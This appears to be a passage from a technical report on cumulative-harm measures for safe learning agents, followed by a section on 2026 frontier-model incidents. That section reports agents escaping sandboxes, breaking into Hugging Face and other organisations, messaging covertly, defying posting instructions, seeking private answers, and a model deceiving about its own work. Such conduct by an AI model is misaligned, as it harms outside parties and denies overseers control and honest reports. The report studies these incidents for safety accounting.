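This result depends partly on the cost, which is 1 whether the state is slightly or enormously too large. Ho repeats the argument with a cost equal to the size of the state, $|x_t|$. If each probe comes at twice the time of the last and the probes grow like the square root of time, the regret after $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. In simulations with $\Delta = 5$, against 80 kinds of attack, the regret never exceeded $34.2\sqrt{T}$. After the full 2.1 million steps, that is at most about 49,500, or 0.024 per step. By then the probes had grown to more than 10,000, whereas the best controller could have guaranteed a peak of 6.

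The controller with the best peak does badly on the same measure. Suppose $\Delta = 5$, $a = 1$, and the only disturbance is 1/6 at the start. The state then stays at 1/6 unless the controller acts. From this state, the controller can infer only that $a$ lies between −5 and 7, which rules out none of the values it already thought possible. The midpoint of those values stays at 0, so the controller does nothing and the state never changes. An informed controller would remove the error in one step, so the regret is exactly $(T-1)/6$. After 2.1 million steps, that is about 349,500, seven times the probing controller's regret.

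| Measure, with Δ = 5 | Controller with the best peak | Controller with growing probes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case peak | 6 | no limit |
| Regret, cost of 1 per step outside the margin | bounded | grows with the number of probes |
| Regret, cost equal to the size of the state | grows in proportion to $T$ | grows like $\sqrt{T}$ |

The last two rows rank the controllers in opposite orders, although both are sums over the same behaviour. Ho concludes that regret can't certify safety. The proof does establish that a bound on regret doesn't limit the peak, but the middle row shows that a sum can rank the controllers in the same order as the peak, depending on the cost assigned to each step.

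In the last row, the controller with the best peak accumulates regret for a state of 1/6, far below the disturbance of 1 that even an informed controller must accept. That regret measures real damage if small errors waste fuel or add wear, as in Maass's agents with one body, but not if only large overshoots do damage. A designer who cares about both can limit the peak and then choose the controller with the lowest total among those that stay within the limit. EMCC cannot replace the peak because it measures how long an unsafe stretch lasts, not how far the state goes.

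No engineer would build the probing controller. It shows what a regret guarantee permits, not how methods with low regret usually behave.

Another limit is that the result comes from a single-author preprint. Readers can check for themselves the argument that no controller can beat $1 + \Delta$, since it takes only the two steps above, and none of Ho's simulated attacks, for $\Delta$ between 0.25 and 500, pushed the midpoint controller past that value. The result also covers only a one-dimensional system. For $n$ interacting quantities, Ho conjectures that the best peak grows like $\Delta^n$, so three quantities with $\Delta = 3$ would give a peak of 27 times some constant.

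The disturbance is also adversarial, always taking the worst value. Random disturbances would seldom combine so badly, and a probe could then reduce the total cost over a long run. Ho acknowledges, citing work by Rantzer, that even against an adversary, probing can be part of the best strategy for minimising an accumulated quadratic cost. Finally, $a$ has to stay constant. If it could change at every step, no controller could guarantee a finite peak once $\Delta$ reached 1.

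### Traps

In Ho's equation, a controller that knows $a$ can bring the state back from 10,000 in a single step, but no controller can repair a burst vessel. Most regret guarantees don't apply to irreversible harm, because they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a two-state example to show why the assumption is needed. In the first state, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action $b$ takes the agent to the second state, a trap where it earns 0 forever whatever it does. A twin environment swaps the two actions. Suppose a learner doesn't know which environment it is in and chooses $a$ first with probability $p$. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is about $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret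 in both.

Researchers avoid this result by ruling out traps. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others reset the agent after every episode, as in the bounds of Efroni and colleagues. A less obvious way to avoid it is to define regret so that it takes the agent's past mistakes as given, as Bowling and Elelimy do. An agent in the trap then has no regret, since every action there is equally good. Kosoy points out that methods that keep exploring at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter, yet can still have sublinear regret by this definition.

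An agent that could meet real traps therefore needs knowledge from a source other than its own trials. Kosoy's agent can hand over any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. For a planning horizon of $h$ steps, the regret grows like $h^{3/4}$ and the number of decisions handed over grows like $h^{1/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 decisions handed over. The proof covers only a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states.

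### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also let the agent ask for help, but they change what it tries to maximise. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The agent's objective is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T ,$$

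which is its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds, including those in which it is still learning.

Low average regret isn't enough here. If an agent has a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, the risks add up to $\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear. But when $T$ is 10,000, the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving every round is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, which is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

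This stricter requirement matters more than the multiplication. The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the per-round risks, so driving that sum to zero would also protect the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum as for the product.

The agent never observes its own risk, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To reuse an answer, it assumes local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In situation $x$, using the mentor's answer for $x'$ instead of the answer for $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, for some constant $L$.

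Even so, their first result is that safety is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, in the worst case the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor would have avoided it with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

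Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, which affects about 450,000 rounds. In each of those rounds, the wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the risks add up to about 11, so the chance of surviving all million rounds is roughly 1 in 77,000.

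The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The agent follows a standard learning method, which gives more weight to candidate policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The standard method limits how often the agent is wrong, while asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each error can be. Both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero as $T$ grows.

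They can do so very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on the share of questions like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With one number, halving the regret bound takes 8 times as many rounds, and halving the question bound takes 64 times as many. With ten numbers, the multipliers are about 2 million and 4 trillion. The result proves that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but not that it will do so within a practical lifetime. It also depends on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application.

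The 2024 paper leaves out ordinary reward, and leaves open whether an agent with only one life could earn it while avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions. Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts independently. If the agent falls into a trap at step 100 of 10,000, its regret therefore includes the reward it misses in the remaining 9,900 steps. Both this regret and the number of questions to the mentor grow more slowly than $T$.

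Reward regret alone would be a weak safeguard late in life, since an agent trapped at step 9,990 loses only ten steps of reward. But the proof starts from algorithms that already meet a stricter guarantee, a low chance of catastrophe, and shows that they also earn nearly as much as the mentor.

### Staying able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, do without a mentor and instead require the agent to remain able to get back. Their example is a novice pilot who lifts a radio-controlled helicopter slightly off the ground and puts it down again, keeping it low enough that it would land safely if the motor stopped.

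A way of exploring is $\delta$-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.99$, up to one helicopter in a hundred may fail to get home. The agent must also know how to return. Suppose it could go to a place where one of two paths leads home and the other is a dead end, and it can't tell which is which. Its chance of getting home from there would be only one half, so it shouldn't go there if $\delta$ is above 0.5.

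The trap argument still applies to this criterion, so the agent has to start with beliefs about its environment that let it judge some actions before trying them. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is also NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The stricter condition keeps the safety guarantee but may make the agent explore less than it safely could. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a related rule to a rover on an unknown map. The rover starts with places known to be safe and cautiously extends its map from there.

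In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a useful rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition of safety, because "it rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". A kitchen robot limited to actions it could undo could never crack an egg. Lowering $\delta$ a little wouldn't help, because the chance of restoring the egg is zero.

The rule can also allow irreversible harm. If the model tracks only the robot's position, the robot could burn a visitor's hand, drive back to its dock and count as having returned safely. A separate cost for injuries, as in Safety Gym, would permit the egg and penalise the burn, but it covers only the harms that a designer thought to include. Reversibility doesn't require the designer to list harms, so it is more useful where nobody can predict what might go wrong.

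## Frontier models in 2026: harm done before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026 most of them are large language models that can work as agents, running code and using websites for hours or days at a time. During development, companies keep these agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that are supposed to prevent their mistakes from hurting anyone, as a simulator does for a robot. In 2026 several agents got out of their sandboxes and affected outside systems before release. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

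A lifetime measure would add up this harm from the start of training. The developers' and evaluators' reports discussed below describe incidents individually and give no such total, so applying cumulative cost to frontier models is this report's own extension.

### Training

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained unauthorized internet access and queried a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The incident involved an outsider, the chatbot's operator, but the clearest harm was to OpenAI, which lost 11 days of training. Testing the finished model couldn't reveal that this incident had happened, though it might show whether the model still tended to do the same thing.

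OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a longer series of events that began in May. The company was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. On 4 July their activity brought the service down. The known harm from the outage was to OpenAI itself.

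When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that the agents had communicated without authorisation, tried to find hidden files and probed the limits of their tools more often as one of the training runs progressed. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour. In the robot tasks, cost usually falls during learning because the agent does harm out of ignorance, but here the harmful behaviour increased as the agents learned. A test at the end is more likely to detect a tendency that grows throughout training, but by then the agents may already have done the damage.

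### Evaluation

In July OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It used fewer safeguards than in its products, in order to see what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers elsewhere, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

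Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. A customer of the cloud company Modal also lost control of part of an application to the agents. One of the research models from the May and June runs was mainly responsible, so a measure that covered only released models would leave the attack out.

The test scores didn't show the break-in either. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader checked for, and breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. Test runs in the robot benchmarks measure a policy harmlessly, but at OpenAI the harm occurred during the test itself. A lifetime that covered only training would therefore omit the incident that OpenAI called its most serious to date, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

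The total harm counted also depends on the length of the period analysed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for 7 to 13 July. The agents sent their first message on 12 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July, so the independent analysis covers 7 of those 69 days.

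Anthropic, another frontier developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were breached and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. A test of the finished models in a properly closed sandbox might find the same tendencies, but it wouldn't record the breaches or the harm to those organisations.

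### Internal deployment

OpenAI's staff also used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. During an internal evaluation, the model published its results on a public code-sharing site despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. In another case, it tried to retrieve private answers that other systems had submitted.

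OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Most of the harm in these examples fell on OpenAI and its staff, though the unauthorised post reached an outside project. A test of the finished model can now detect such failures, but only because OpenAI first observed them in use.

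### Holding back a model and pausing a run

In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

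This decision was based on the model's final performance, so it would have been right even if the model had never accessed an outside system in training. OpenAI paused training in September because of how the research model behaved while learning, which would have justified the pause even if that model had gone on to pass every test. OpenAI told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused.

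Withholding a model protects its future users, while pausing a run protects anyone its agents might reach in the meantime, but neither decision undoes harm that has already happened.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. A frontier model's lifetime total of harm depends on precautions like these as well as on the model's own tendencies, since the same model would do less harm in a better sandbox. The total is therefore more useful for judging a developer than for comparing two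 models.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, when it said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as ways to slow down when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but according to InfoCom it said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents.

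### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI.

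Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding agents for cheating and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. They should also keep unalterable records of what agents do and monitor the agents live, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before the run does harm. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Performance reviews for the managers in charge of the run should cover their responsibility for any incidents.

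The unalterable records would supply the data for a cumulative cost, which would show whether the predictions in earlier safety cases had been right. If a developer had predicted no outside contact in three runs and agents had got out in two of them, its managers would have good reason to doubt its prediction for a fourth. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a total built from these records alone would miss harm done when staff use a model for practical work.

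### What to count

Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, but frontier developers have no agreed equivalent. The harm Anthropic disclosed could count as three breached organisations or as 15 affected systems, the number that Anadolu Agency says ran one model's malicious software. OpenAI's agents filled a German community wiki with messages to one another, which could count as one affected wiki, as the more than 15,000 edits reported by Fortune (2026), or as the more than 18,000 messages given in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026).

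The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to label events, classed the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack together as an incident. It had earlier classed a report of agents escaping containment as a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred (*OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026)). The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki takeover fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

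It can even be unclear whether an action did more harm than good. The results that OpenAI's model published without permission described a faster way to train a small language model, and the entries that set six later records in a public contest cited them. On another occasion, the same model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on one machine, but the command timed out, so it would add nothing to a count of actual damage.

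A lifetime account doesn't need a single unit. A developer can report separate totals for outside systems entered, private data taken, hours that outsiders spent cleaning up, and near misses. If one developer does better on every total, the comparison needs no weights. Otherwise, readers can apply their own, as the regulator and the insurer did with agents A and B. OpenAI already ranks incidents for review by their severity and their effect on third parties, so some sorting is practical. Developers should also report the worst single incident alongside the totals, so that thousands of wiki edits don't obscure one break-in.

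### What to divide by

Calculating a cost rate requires a measure of exposure, such as hours of agent work or the number of tool calls (commands an agent issues). The incident reports described here don't include such a figure for a model's lifetime. On 16 September, OpenAI published six more reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

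AiNews reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of tasks performed by its internal coding agents, and that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1% of the traffic. These figures cover only the models' use as internal coding agents, not their training or evaluation. Tasks are also a poor unit of measurement when one lasts a minute and another a week.

A total is still useful without a denominator. Millions of other successful tasks don't reduce Hugging Face's losses. Exposure matters when comparing developers of different sizes, and developers could count tool calls from the records that OpenAI wants them to keep. They should publish the rate and the total together, because a company that halves its incidents per tool call while making ten times as many calls causes five times as many incidents.

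### Incidents that nobody noticed

A simulator records every unsafe step, whereas OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An internal team had seen some of the agents' messages in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't understand what they meant. Outsiders later found more agent activity that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, including nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

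Some gaps may remain. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

Any total is therefore a minimum, and its publisher should say so and revise it as more incidents are found. Two independent searches can help estimate roughly how many were missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents, outsiders find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The developer found two thirds of the outsiders' incidents, so if it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. This estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when agents conceal what they do. Unalterable records help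 here too, because a better monitor can search them for missed incidents years later.

### A reason to look less

If regulators or customers judge developers by their reported totals, a company can improve its score by searching less thoroughly or reporting late. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

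OpenAI has responded with a voluntary reporting framework, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex cases. The most serious harm may well be among the complex cases.

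Final tests have the same problem, because a developer can choose easy tests or publish only the good results. The stronger remedy is to give outsiders access to the records and penalize concealment more than disclosure. An incident that outsiders discover could count more heavily than one the developer reports promptly, and a developer could publish how much of its agents' activity it searched. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. Without them, a company that finds 40 incidents and stops to fix the causes may lose business to one that has 200 and reports five.
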